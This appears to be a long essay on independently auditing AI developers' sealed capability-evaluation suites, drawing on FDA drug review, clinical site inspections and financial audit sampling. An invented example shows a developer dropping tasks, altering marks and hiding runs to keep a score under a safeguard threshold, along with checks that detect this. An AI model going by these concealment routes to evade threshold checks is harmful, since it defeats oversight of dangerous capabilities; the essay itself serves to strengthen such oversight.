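| FDA's reading of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published otherwise | Not published |
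|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. The missing and rewritten trials also made the drugs look more effective. The average effect in the journals was 32% larger than in the FDA's data, and for individual drugs it was 11% to 69% larger.

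The FDA could do this better than any journal reader because a sponsor must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to win approval for a new drug. Most of the gap that Turner's group found came from trials that no reader could have known to ask for, so the group did not need to suspect any single article of fraud.

A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA again judged half of them positive, and journals published all 15 of those as positive. Journals published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same method. The exaggeration of the average effect fell by half, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues think registration and the reporting laws probably helped, but say lawsuits and bad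 publicity might have caused much of the improvement anyway.

Two of the remaining cases show how a change of method can make failed trials look successful. Both were trials of desvenlafaxine that had missed the primary endpoint. The company published them together in one article, pooled the patients and changed how it handled people who dropped out. The planned method took each dropout's last recorded score as the final one, while the replacement was a statistical model that uses all of a patient's earlier scores. The pooled result was significant. The article reported it in the abstract but did not mention the two failures until the fifth page of the results.

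Turner and colleagues could separate the effects of the two changes because they had the FDA's figures for the planned method. When they pooled the trials without changing how dropouts were handled, the result was not significant (P = 0.27). The new method is legitimate, and some statisticians prefer it. Siebert and colleagues found an esketamine trial for which the FDA had asked for this kind of model and the EMA for a different one. But a reader who saw only the pooled result could not have known how much it depended on the choice of method.

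### Categories, control groups and subgroups

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, compared its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in depressed adolescents. The 2001 article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the company's own documents underlying the dataset and reached a different result. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that these documents ran to tens of thousands of pages.

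MDedge reported that patients on paroxetine improved by 10.7 points on a standard depression scale and those on placebo by 9.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.20). Le Noury and colleagues concluded that neither drug worked and that both increased harms.

The harms were harder to recover than the scores. Doctors write down side effects in their own words, and the sponsor then sorts them into categories. *Sharing Individual Participant Data* describes how the team read the original case report forms for 34% of the 275 participants and found events filed under "mood lability" that they thought belonged under "suicidality". A checker with only the sponsor's coded dataset could have reproduced the sponsor's table of side effects exactly without learning that these events might be misclassified.

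Recategorising events involves judgement, and a team that set out to correct a notorious article may not have been neutral. The team also read forms for only about a third of the patients. But the finding that paroxetine was no better than placebo did not depend on how events were categorised. In 2025, after more than 20 years of criticism, the journal attached an expression of concern to the 2001 article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

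Regulators can also use raw data to test a sponsor's choice of comparison group. Sarepta makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. To argue that it worked, the company compared treated boys with *external controls*, untreated patients from outside its trial. This comparison is fair only if both groups would have done equally well without treatment. The FDA had the data from Sarepta's one randomised trial, so a statistical reviewer compared that trial's placebo patients with the external controls. The placebo patients did numerically better, as reported in Pink Sheet's *Sarepta’s External Controls Analysis Weakened By Elevidys Placebo Data Comparison*. Neither group had received Elevidys, so at least some of its apparent benefit could have come from the choice of controls.

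A trial can meet its primary endpoint and still hide a problem that reviewers find in the data. Craven (2025), in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*, reported on an article by researchers in Beijing about three cancer drugs:

- Olaparib did well across its whole trial, but the FDA found that prostate cancer patients without a BRCA gene variant might do worse on it. The agency approved it only for patients with the variant.
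- In a trial of sotorasib, patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. The FDA found that doctors' readings of the scans favoured it, and that the company had asked for some scans to be read again, which altered the interim results.
- Ciltacabtagene autoleucel delayed cancer's progress overall, but overall survival tended to be worse in the first ten months after treatment.

The Beijing researchers call this a pattern and conclude that peer review isn't strict enough for complex raw data. But they picked the three drugs themselves, so the examples can't show how common the problem is, especially since all three had gone before an FDA advisory committee, which the agency tends to consult about difficult cases. The examples do show what a reviewer can find by splitting an average into its parts.

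### When the regulator departs from the plan

Access to raw data also lets the regulator search for a favourable result. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a January 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 24 drugs that the FDA had approved on an early sign of benefit. For two of them, aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA had relied on analyses outside the sponsor's original plan.

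Biogen stopped two identically designed trials of aducanumab early, after an interim analysis suggested that the drug would fail to slow cognitive decline. When the remaining data came in, one trial had succeeded and the other had not. The FDA worked with Biogen to explain the difference, then analyzed whether the drug reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. It did, and in June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval on the theory that fewer plaques would probably mean slower decline.

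The FDA's statisticians opposed approval. Their reviewer argued that the only valid analysis was the planned one, and that no convincing evidence linked the plaques to patients' health. Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*, whose title quotes the statistical review, reported that the agency's clinical review nevertheless treated the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the successful trial was not primary evidence of effectiveness, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA never asked them to vote on accelerated approval, and three resigned in protest.

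The officials who overruled the statisticians argued that patients had few alternatives and that the law requires only that the early sign be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In 2023 a trial of lecanemab, a similar plaque-clearing drug, confirmed a clinical benefit, which gave the theory about plaques some support. But that doesn't show that aducanumab worked, and nobody will find out from its own confirmatory trial, because Biogen abandoned the trial and stopped selling the drug in 2024.

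The FDA steered the sponsor of eteplirsen, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, towards a different endpoint after deciding that the original data were unreliable. The review team still concluded that the effect was too small, but the head of the FDA's drug centre approved the drug, and the commissioner upheld the decision. Three more Duchenne drugs later won approval on the same endpoint. One of their reviewers doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier approvals, according to HHS OIG.

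The HHS inspector general did not judge whether any approval was right. The report also does not show that such cases are common, because investigators chose 10 of the 24 drugs after hearing concerns about them. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to an internal council for advice. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

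The statistical reviewer in the aducanumab case had the data, understood the problem and reported it in writing, but lacked the authority to stop the approval. The public knows about the disagreement largely because the FDA published the reviews.

### A submission package for a sealed suite

A developer could give an outside checker the same kind of package for a sealed suite without making any of it public.

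| Drug submission | Sealed suite |
|---|---|
| Data as collected (SDTM) | One row for every attempt the developer started, with the task, model version, harness version, start and end times, final output and reason for stopping |
| Data ready for analysis (ADaM) | One row per attempt with its mark, whether it counts towards the score and, if not, why |
| Define file | The meaning of every column and code, including what counts as a pass |
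| Analysis programs | The scoring code with everything it depends on, and the script that turns marks into a percentage |
| Reviewer's guides | A plain account of repaired tasks, changed settings, repeated runs and known faults |
| Protocol and analysis plan | The sealed deposit that the developer made before the first attempt |

The row for attempts as collected is the one a developer is most likely to leave incomplete. Engineers often discard failed runs, usually because a server crashed or a setting was wrong, and may not think of them as data. But a checker can't judge whether a run should have been discarded if it isn't in the file.

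After receiving the package, the checker could follow the same order as the FDA. In the invented example, 200 tasks with five attempts each should give 1,000 rows. The checker would look for duplicates, missing marks and rows with a different model version, then run the scoring code on the saved outputs to see whether it produces 380 passes. Adding up the recorded marks would be quicker but would repeat any mistake the code made the first time.

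The checker could then calculate a separate score for each type of task. Suppose 100 of the tasks involve debugging and 100 involve making code run faster. The model could pass 100 of the 500 debugging attempts (20%) and 280 of the 500 speed attempts (56%), and its overall score would still be 38%. If the developer set its threshold because it feared rapid gains in computing efficiency, 56% on the speed tasks would be alarming. It would be a good reason to ask whether the overall score was the right measure, much as the FDA asked about olaparib. It would not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the developer had committed to the overall score.

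The sotorasib trial suggests another check. If a developer rereads surprising passes and changes some to fails, but never rereads surprising failures, every correction lowers the score. Listing the original and revised marks in separate columns would make this easy to spot.

Comparisons with humans need similar care. A developer might say that its researchers solve 70% of the tasks, so a model that solves 38% is no cause for concern. But if those researchers wrote some of the tasks or had a week instead of a day, the comparison has the same problem as the one with Sarepta's external controls. The checker could ask a few other researchers to attempt a sample of the tasks under the model's conditions and see whether they do as well as the developer's researchers.

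The checker could work on the files without taking copies. Siebert and colleagues accessed three of their ten datasets through a remote desktop that the company monitored, and a developer could offer the same arrangement. Letting the checker see everything but restricting what they can take away would be a better way to protect secrets than heavy redaction. Anonymisation removed patients' body weights from two of the trials, and one company warned that it made an exact match impossible even with the original code. Similarly, if a developer blacks out parts of its transcripts, the scoring code may no longer work on them.

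Because new models follow one another so quickly, the developer would need to assemble the package while running the suite. A common format across developers would also help, since a checker who visits three AI companies may otherwise have to learn three log formats. Participants in the EMA's pilot found the CDISC formats adequate for review, even though many regulators were new to them.

### Forty dropped tasks

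Suppose the checker notices that the task numbers in the invented suite run up to 240, but the developer reported results for only 200 tasks. The developer explains that it dropped the other 40 as faulty after the run. The model had made five attempts at each dropped task, so the score leaves out 200 attempts, 150 of which the model passed.

If those attempts count, the model passed 380 + 150 = 530 of 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 attempts. Its score is 44%, above the 40% threshold, so the developer should have added its safeguards.

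| Treatment of the 40 tasks | Passes | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 380 | 1,000 | 38% |
| Kept, with the original marks | 530 | 1,200 | 44% |
| Kept, with every attempt a failure | 380 | 1,200 | 32% |

The pass rate on the dropped tasks is the warning sign. If the faults had nothing to do with difficulty, the model should have passed about 38% of the 200 dropped attempts, or 76, and dropping them would hardly have changed the score. It passed 150, or 75%. The conclusion would have held if it had passed fewer than 100, because 100 passes would have brought the total to 480 out of 1,200, which is exactly 40%.

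Tasks that the model passed may have been dropped for a good reason. A task can be faulty because it is too easy, for instance if someone left the answer in a file the model could open. The model would then pass without showing any skill, and dropping the task would be right. A high pass rate among the dropped tasks therefore can't show whether they were dropped properly, and the checker has to examine them one by one.

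Before looking at the marks, the checker should apply the exclusion rule in the developer's deposit to all 40 excluded tasks and to a sample of the 200 that the developer kept. If the checker rejects the developer's reasons for excluding some tasks, those tasks go back in with their original marks. It wouldn't take many to change the result. Restoring twelve tasks with the same 75% pass rate would add 45 passes and 60 attempts, for a score of 425 out of 1,060, or 40.1%.

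Since twelve tasks can decide the outcome, the checker's choices also need scrutiny. A checker who had already seen the results could find reasons to restore whichever twelve would change the outcome, just as the FDA found a new endpoint for aducanumab. The checker should therefore write down how it will judge exclusions before opening the results, and report the score under the developer's rule alongside its own. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, someone with the power to delay a release has to decide between them, and the checker's written reasons should stay on record even if that person overrules the checker.

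All of this assumes the package includes the 40 tasks. A developer could instead delete their 200 rows and renumber the remaining tasks from 1 to 200. The checker would then count 380 passes in 1,000 attempts, reproduce the 38% score exactly and find nothing wrong, unless someone had kept a copy of the original task list.

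## Checking records against their source

If a developer deletes 200 rows from its results, a recount of the remaining rows will match its reported figure, even though that figure is wrong. Records can also be complete but wrong. FDA scientists found signs of this when they remeasured stored blood plasma from a study of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and compared their figures with those of the contractor that had done the original analysis. According to *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns*, the contractor seemed to have altered the volume of plasma it tested, probably to make the peak level of the drug under review look lower, relative to the comparison drug, than it was. Someone could have repeated every later calculation from the contractor's figures without noticing.

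A checker therefore has to trace reported figures back to the *source record*, the original document or log each figure came from. In a trial this is usually the patient's chart. In company accounts it may be a signed delivery note or a bank statement. For a sealed suite it is the transcript and the logs of the computers that ran the attempt.

### How the FDA checks a clinic's records

The FDA can't read every patient's chart, so it sends inspectors to a few of the clinics in a trial. They visit an average of two or three clinics per trial protocol, according to *FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (Alfaro, 2024), a training talk by a pharmacologist in the FDA office that directs the inspections. A drug review doesn't have to include inspections, but the office usually requests them for drugs with a new active ingredient.

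A software tool helps choose which clinics to inspect by giving each one a risk score. The score is based on how many patients the clinic enrolled, how well the drug worked there, any complaints, the numbers of serious side effects and protocol departures, and the time since the last inspection. Reviewers and statisticians add clinics that the score misses, such as one whose patients have an unusually large influence on the primary endpoint.

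FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that US law requires clinics and sponsors to give inspectors access to all relevant paper and electronic records, and to the computer systems that hold or process them. The agency can arrive unannounced. A clinic can't refuse access on grounds of confidentiality, because the agency must still protect trade secrets.

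At the clinic, inspectors compare the sponsor's submitted data with the original records. If the sponsor's file gives a patient's blood pressure as 142 at week 12, the chart should contain a reading of 142, with the date and the name of whoever took it. Inspectors concentrate on the main outcomes, side effects and departures from the protocol. They can also follow a sampling plan that the FDA's reviewers send with the assignment.

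Alfaro gives an example from a late-stage trial in which a doctor rated each patient on ten scales, from 0 to 6, and entered the ratings on an electronic device. The protocol required the ratings before a three-hour infusion of the drug. Two patients' infusions ended at 12:30 and 12:40, but the device recorded that the doctor began entering their ratings at 12:45 and 12:52. The doctor claimed to have examined the patients beforehand and entered the scores from memory, but had no notes to prove it. For some patients the doctor had also logged in as a colleague, which mattered because the doctor was not supposed to see other information about the patients. The ratings would have looked normal in the sponsor's dataset, and only the timestamps and login records revealed the problems.

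The FDA recommended a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions (here, presumably, without the doubtful ratings) to see whether the conclusion holds. It classified the clinic as "voluntary action indicated", which covers faults that do not call for regulatory action. This is the middle of three classes, between "no action indicated" and "official action indicated".

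The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* counts 609 inspections of clinical investigators, the doctors who run trials at individual clinics. Of these, 484 (79%) needed no action, 110 (18%) needed voluntary action and 15 (2.5%) needed official action. The results looked worse in 1997, when 40% of 302 inspections within the United States needed no action, 56% needed voluntary action and 3% needed official action, according to the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999).

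Better record-keeping and more lenient grading may each explain some of the improvement. Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reported that inspectors had complained to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FDA's drug centre downgraded their recommended classifications. The figures also don't give the rate of bad records across all clinics. The FDA picks clinics for their risk and influence, so, as the Institute of Medicine noted, the findings don't generalise to clinics it doesn't inspect.

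### What regulators do with unreliable data

According to *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015), the FDA typically excludes data from clinics in the worst class. This can change a trial's result. In a large trial of apixaban, another drug against blood clots, a clinic in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that clinic's patients, the trial's reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

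Failed inspections at some sites can lead a regulator to distrust a whole trial. The FDA carried out 16 inspections at sites of RECORD 4, which tested rivaroxaban in patients having orthopaedic surgery. Eight received the worst classification, with findings that included discarded medical records, falsification and staff finding out without authorisation which drug patients were getting. The FDA judged the entire study unreliable instead of excluding only the failed sites.

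European assessors reasoned similarly about ceftobiprole, an antibiotic for skin infections. Each round of checks led them to exclude more clinics, until they could no longer assume that the remaining ones were sound. Terré, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, found 57 refused or withdrawn applications whose public assessment reports mention an inspection. The inspection cast doubt on the data in 28 of them. This rate of about half is not typical, because all these applications failed and the EMA tends to mention an inspection when it influenced the decision.

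The opposite problem is showing that one bad clinic is an isolated case. The Institute of Medicine describes a cancer trial in which regulators learned, after the FDA had approved a new use for the drug, that one of the 157 clinics had falsified data. Removing that clinic didn't change the result, but patients' lives depended on the drug, and auditing all 157 clinics was impractical. FDA statisticians calculated how much each clinic contributed to the result and found that the benefit stayed significant until they removed all 15 of the most influential clinics.

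The FDA then audited 41 clinics: all of the top four, two-thirds of the next 11, a third of the other clinics with more than 50 patients and 15% of the 129 smaller ones. Ten of the 41 were chosen because of specific suspicions or earlier inspections. At every clinic, auditors checked 13 items in each patient's records. Nearly all matched the submitted data, and the drug still did better when the statisticians excluded every clinic with any discrepancy. The audit took place ten years after the trial and was too expensive to repeat for every application, but its design is good because it gives most attention to the records that matter most while leaving every clinic some chance of a visit.

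### How many items an auditor has to check

Financial auditors face the same choice in every audit, and they use arithmetic to make it. A company might have tens of thousands of unpaid customer invoices, which its accounts show as a single figure for *receivables*, the money customers owe it. The auditor wants to know whether that figure is roughly right without checking every invoice.

The auditor starts by setting a *tolerable error*, the largest error that would not change the conclusion. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US-listed companies, calls this "tolerable misstatement". The auditor then chooses an acceptable risk of approving a figure that is wrong by more than this, which the standard calls the risk of incorrect acceptance. Many auditors aim for 5%. A sample can also make a sound figure look wrong, but that mostly wastes time, since the auditor will do more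 work and discover the mistake.

Auditors can combine targeted and random selection. They individually examine any item that is large or suspicious enough to matter by itself. They then sample the rest, giving every item a chance of selection so that they can project the result. In the standard's example, an auditor checks every twentieth of 1,000 items and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 among the 50. Because the sample is a twentieth of the items, the projected error is $60,000. Auditors add errors from the individually examined items to that total without projecting them, because those items don't represent any others.

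The standard allows auditors to choose samples by judgement instead of statistics, but expects such samples to be at least about as large. One statistical method, *monetary-unit sampling*, treats each dollar in the account, rather than each invoice, as the thing to sample. When the auditor expects to find no errors, the formula is:

Sample size = book value × confidence factor ÷ tolerable error

The confidence factor for a 5% risk is 3. If a company reports $100 million of receivables and the auditor can tolerate an error of $4 million, the auditor samples 100 × 3 ÷ 4 = 75 items.

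The factor comes from the chance that a sample misses the error. If $4 million of the $100 million is fictitious, a dollar picked at random has a 96% chance of being genuine, and the chance that 75 such dollars are all genuine is 0.96⁷⁵, or 4.7%. An auditor who checks 75 items and finds no errors can therefore be about 95% confident that the error is below $4 million. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the company, so an account of $1 billion with a tolerable error of $40 million would also need 75 items.

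The auditor lists the invoices in order, picks a random starting dollar and then selects every 1,333,333rd dollar after it ($100 million divided by 75). Each invoice that contains a selected dollar goes into the sample. An invoice for $2 million is certain to be chosen, while one for $20,000 has a 1.5% chance. This method suits a search for overstatement because a large invoice can be overstated by more than a small one.

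Suppose one of the 75 invoices, recorded at $10,000, should have been $6,000. The invoice is overstated by 40% of its recorded value, so the auditor assumes that 40% of the $1.33 million it represents is also wrong, about $533,000. This best estimate is far below $4 million, but one error in the sample also raises the confidence factor from 3 to about 4.75, which brings the upper limit to $4.9 million. The auditor can no longer accept the balance on this evidence. A sample of 75 is enough only if it contains no errors, so an auditor who expects a few should start with a larger sample.

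Auditors can also justify a smaller sample if they have other evidence. A model in AS 2315 multiplies the chances that each safeguard misses an error. If the company's own controls would miss it half the time and the auditor's other tests 30% of the time, the sample can have a 33% chance of missing it and the overall risk will still be 5%. The confidence factor drops to 1.1 and the sample to 28 items. But the 50% and 30% are the auditor's own judgements, so an auditor who trusts the client too much will check too little.

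### Invented entries and missing ones

The 75 invoices came from the company's own list, so checking them can reveal false or overstated invoices but not missing ones. Auditors use two tests that run in opposite directions.

An auditor checks that entries in the accounts are real by tracing them back to the source documents. Each recorded sale should have an order, a delivery note and a payment. To find missing entries, the auditor works forward from the documents to the accounts, because no sample of recorded sales, however large, can include a sale that was never recorded. AS 2315 gives the example of sampling shipping documents to find goods that left the warehouse but were never recorded as sales.

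Medical regulators have a version of the forward test. Makers of devices such as artificial hips often send a clinic twice as many as it will use, because patients need different sizes. Each device should be implanted or returned. The Institute of Medicine notes that if devices are missing, the FDA can't reconstruct what happened to them, and someone may have implanted one without reporting the result.

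Which test matters more depends on whether the company wants the figure to be higher or lower. A company that wants to look profitable has a reason to invent sales or leave out debts, so an auditor tests sales backwards and debts forwards. The developer in the invented example wants a low score, so it has a reason to leave out passes but not to make them up.

### Wirecard's bank balances

The backward test fails if the company controls the source document. Auditors try to prevent this through *confirmation*, asking an outside party, such as a bank or a customer, to tell them directly what it holds or owes.

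Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main share index. In June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. The money was supposedly in accounts that a trustee managed at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks replied that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were fake. Within days Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency.

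Earlier audits had accepted similar balances. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion, and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and argued that even a thorough audit may not uncover such collusion. That is fair in general, but a forged letter works only if the auditor accepts it from the forger, and asking OCBC directly would have been routine.

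American rules now cover this situation more firmly, although they would not have applied to Wirecard, which was listed in Frankfurt. The PCAOB's new standard on confirmation, AS 2310, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Auditors should confirm cash that third parties hold, and normally receivables as well, but they can instead look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside party (Federal Register, 2023). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the auditor must control the whole confirmation process, from choosing the items to sending the requests and receiving the replies. If confirmation produces no reliable evidence, auditors have to use other procedures, according to the SEC order approving the standard.

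A folder of transcripts that the developer's staff chose and sent is the sealed suite's equivalent of the trustee's screenshot. The checker should choose the attempts and fetch their transcripts directly from the storage system.

### Ninety-two transcripts

The checker of the invented suite has rerun the scoring code and got 380 passes out of 1,000, or 38%. It now needs to know whether any of the 620 failures were really passes. If 20 were, the score would reach the developer's 40% threshold, so the tolerable error is 19.

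A mark is either right or wrong, so the checker can count transcripts instead of dollars. AS 2315 has a similar example for testing a company's controls, in which 60 clean items are enough to conclude that the rate of lapses is probably below 5%. Here the critical rate is 20 out of 620, or 3.2%. If exactly 20 failures are wrong, a transcript picked at random has a 96.8% chance of being right, and the chance that 92 are all right is 0.968⁹², or about 5%. If the checker reads 92 randomly chosen failures and finds no mistake, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 620 are wrong. (The true risk is slightly lower, about 4%, because the checker never draws the same transcript twice.)

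The sample has to draw individual failed attempts from the whole list. Reading every failure on a few tasks would save effort, because the checker would have fewer tasks to learn, but scoring faults tend to affect a whole task, since the same code marks all its attempts. Suppose there are four failures on each of 155 tasks, and 20 wrong marks are on five of those tasks. A checker who picks 23 tasks at random and reads all 92 failures on them has about a 44% chance of missing all five.

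The reader should decide whether the model solved the task in each transcript under the developer's deposited rule before looking at the recorded mark. Reading this way offers little protection if the reader knows that every transcript was marked a failure, so the checker should mix in some passes. The reader should also compare the transcript's times and model version with the server's log, as the FDA's inspectors did with the rating device. We learn little about the model from an attempt that stopped after ten minutes when the deposited limit was eight hours.

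Such an attempt is invalid rather than wrongly marked, and it affects the score less. Correcting a failure to a pass adds one to the 380 passes, while removing an invalid failure only reduces the total of 1,000 attempts. Removing 50 invalid failures raises the score to 40%, as in the earlier case of ten unsolvable tasks, and so does correcting 20 wrong marks. The checker can therefore count each invalid failure as 0.4 of a wrong mark and add it to the wrong marks.

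The checker may also want to allow for faults elsewhere. AS 2315 ordinarily sets a lower tolerable error for the sampled part of an account than for the whole, in case the rest also contains errors. If the checker allows for five passes lost to such faults, 15 wrong marks are enough to matter, and the sample grows to 123.

If a transcript takes half an hour to read, 92 take about 46 hours, less than the average of 70 hours the FDA spent on each domestic clinic inspection in the 1990s. Reading all 620 transcripts would take one person nearly eight working weeks. That is a long wait for a developer ready to release a model, but a reasonable amount of work for a team.

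Besides the random sample, the checker should read the failures most likely to be wrong. These include attempts that ran out of time, marks that someone changed by hand, and single failures on tasks that the model passed four times out of five. The checker should correct any mistakes it finds, but it shouldn't use them to estimate the error rate among the other failures, or count a clean result as part of the 92.

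The checker also needs a rule for lost transcripts. Under AS 2315, auditors testing controls ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a lapse, while those testing balances ask whether their conclusion would still hold if the item were wrong. Auditors also consider why the item is missing. If three of the 92 transcripts no longer exist, the checker should count them as mistakes until the developer produces other evidence.

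### When the sample contains a mistake

One mistake in 92 suggests about seven among the 620, which would raise the score only to 38.7%. The sample was just large enough to rule out 20 wrong marks if it contained no mistakes, so it can no longer rule them out, though the developer may well argue that this changes nothing.

| Mistakes found in 92 | Estimated wrong marks in 620 | Corrected score | Chance of finding so few if 20 are wrong |
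|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 7 | 38.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 13 | 39.3% | 43% |
| 3 | 20 | 40.0% | 65% |

The checker should first find the cause of the wrong score. If the scoring code rejected a correct answer because of an extra blank line, the same fault has probably affected other attempts, and reading more transcripts is a slow way to find them. The developer can repair the code and rerun it on the saved outputs of all 1,000 attempts, including the passes. The checker then draws a new random sample from the remaining failures.

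If the mistake looks like a one-off, the checker can extend the sample. To get back to a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the score, it needs 146 transcripts with no more than one mistake, so it must read another 54 and find none. Allowing this extension raises the overall risk to about 7%, so the checker should decide before it starts whether to allow it. If it finds a second mistake, it would be sensible to read every transcript.

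Deliberate errors need different treatment. AS 2315 directs auditors to consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their size, and notes that fraud ordinarily has wider implications. If an engineer changed a pass to a failure by hand without a reason, the projection of seven wrong marks is irrelevant. The engineer may have changed others in ways that a transcript doesn't reveal, and the checker can no longer rely on anything else the engineer handled.

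### Finding runs that nobody reported

All 92 transcripts come from the developer's list of 1,000 attempts, so checking them can't uncover an attempt that the developer removed from the list. To find one, the checker has to start from the *compute logs*, the records that computers keep of the jobs they run, and trace those jobs to the reported attempts.

A small number of missing runs can matter. If the developer left out 34 attempts that the model had passed, the true score would be 414 out of 1,034, just over 40%. By the same arithmetic as before, a random sample of 90 log entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing attempts. In practice, sampling is unnecessary because a computer can match every log entry to a row in the results within minutes, and a person needs to look only at the entries without a match.

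Some of these entries will have innocent explanations, such as a server crash or an engineer trying out a task before the real test. For each one, the developer should give a reason that fits the exclusion rule in its deposit, and the checker should look at the output if it survives. An attempt can stay out if it crashed before the model had done anything, but one that finished, passed and then disappeared has to be put back in.

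A developer could hide runs by filing them under another project. The checker can find them by searching the model's server logs for all projects for the wording of the tasks. It can also compare the chip time recorded in the results file with the chip time in the logs. If the file lists 2,000 hours for 1,000 attempts but the logs show 2,400 hours on the suite, the unexplained 400 hours are enough for 200 more attempts at two hours each.

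The logs also belong to the developer, so they raise the same problem as Wirecard's screenshots. If the developer rents its computers, the checker can ask the cloud company directly for its usage records, as an auditor asks a bank. If the developer owns them, no outsider holds a copy. The next best option is to give the checker, from before the first attempt, either read-only access to the live logging system or a copy of each entry as the system creates it. An engineer could still run the suite on a machine that keeps no logs. But to delete a run from a machine that does, they would have to alter the job record, the server log and the chip-hour totals consistently, before the checker's copy arrived.

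## Paying, suing and inspecting auditors

A checker who finds deleted runs in a developer's logs may still have reasons not to report them. In company audits, the audited company pays the audit firm, which can lose the client if it is too strict. The firm can usually be too lenient without being caught, because most companies' accounts are roughly right. Lawmakers have mostly kept this payment arrangement and tried to counteract its effects with independence rules, personal penalties, lawsuits and inspections.

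### Independence rules after Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy trader Enron, which used partnerships to hide its debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a partner who challenged the accounts put more than the audit fee at risk. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had lost its clients.

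The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped audit firms from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial computer systems, internal auditing and several other services. It also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand it to another partner after five years. An *audit committee* of directors, rather than the company's managers, now appoints the auditor, sets its pay and receives its reports. These directors may take no fees from the company beyond their pay for serving on the board.

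These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the committee still spends the company's money. Firms also still break them. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the most common apparent breaches concerned services that the audit committee had to approve in advance, unpaid fees, and financial or employment ties with clients. Unpaid fees matter because they give the auditor a reason to keep the client in business. The inspectors say that such a breach doesn't necessarily mean the firm lost its objectivity.

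The ban on selling other services would carry over easily to AI. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that approves safety controls it helped to design. An evaluator that had helped write a sealed suite would have the same conflict of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may offer them, but that doesn't invalidate the example.

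### Personal penalties for false statements

Before 2002, a chief executive could plausibly blame the accountants for false accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditor about any significant weakness in the company's controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. The Act also makes it illegal for executives to mislead the auditor.

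Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. The certificate probably does more to prevent fraud than to punish it, because executives who have to sign a report tend to ask their subordinates for similar assurances.

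Drug regulation punishes the people who supply false data. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, and the FDA's application forms warn signatories about this. Prosecutors can also use general fraud laws. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, claimed to have enrolled more than 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek but invented many of them. She pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

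A developer's research chief could sign a similar certificate for a sealed suite. It would state that the results file lists every attempt anyone started, that the developer excluded only the listed items, and that the tested model is the one on sale. A developer could still delete 40 awkward tasks and renumber the rest, but a named person would have signed a false statement. The federal false-statement law would apply if the developer lied to a government testing body, but generally not if the certificate went only to a private evaluator.

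### When investors can sue

Investors can sue an auditor under two main federal rules, which demand very different proof.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue the auditor if the audited accounts in the *registration statement*, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, are materially false. They don't have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them. The auditor avoids liability only if it can show that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts, which is known as the *due diligence defence*.

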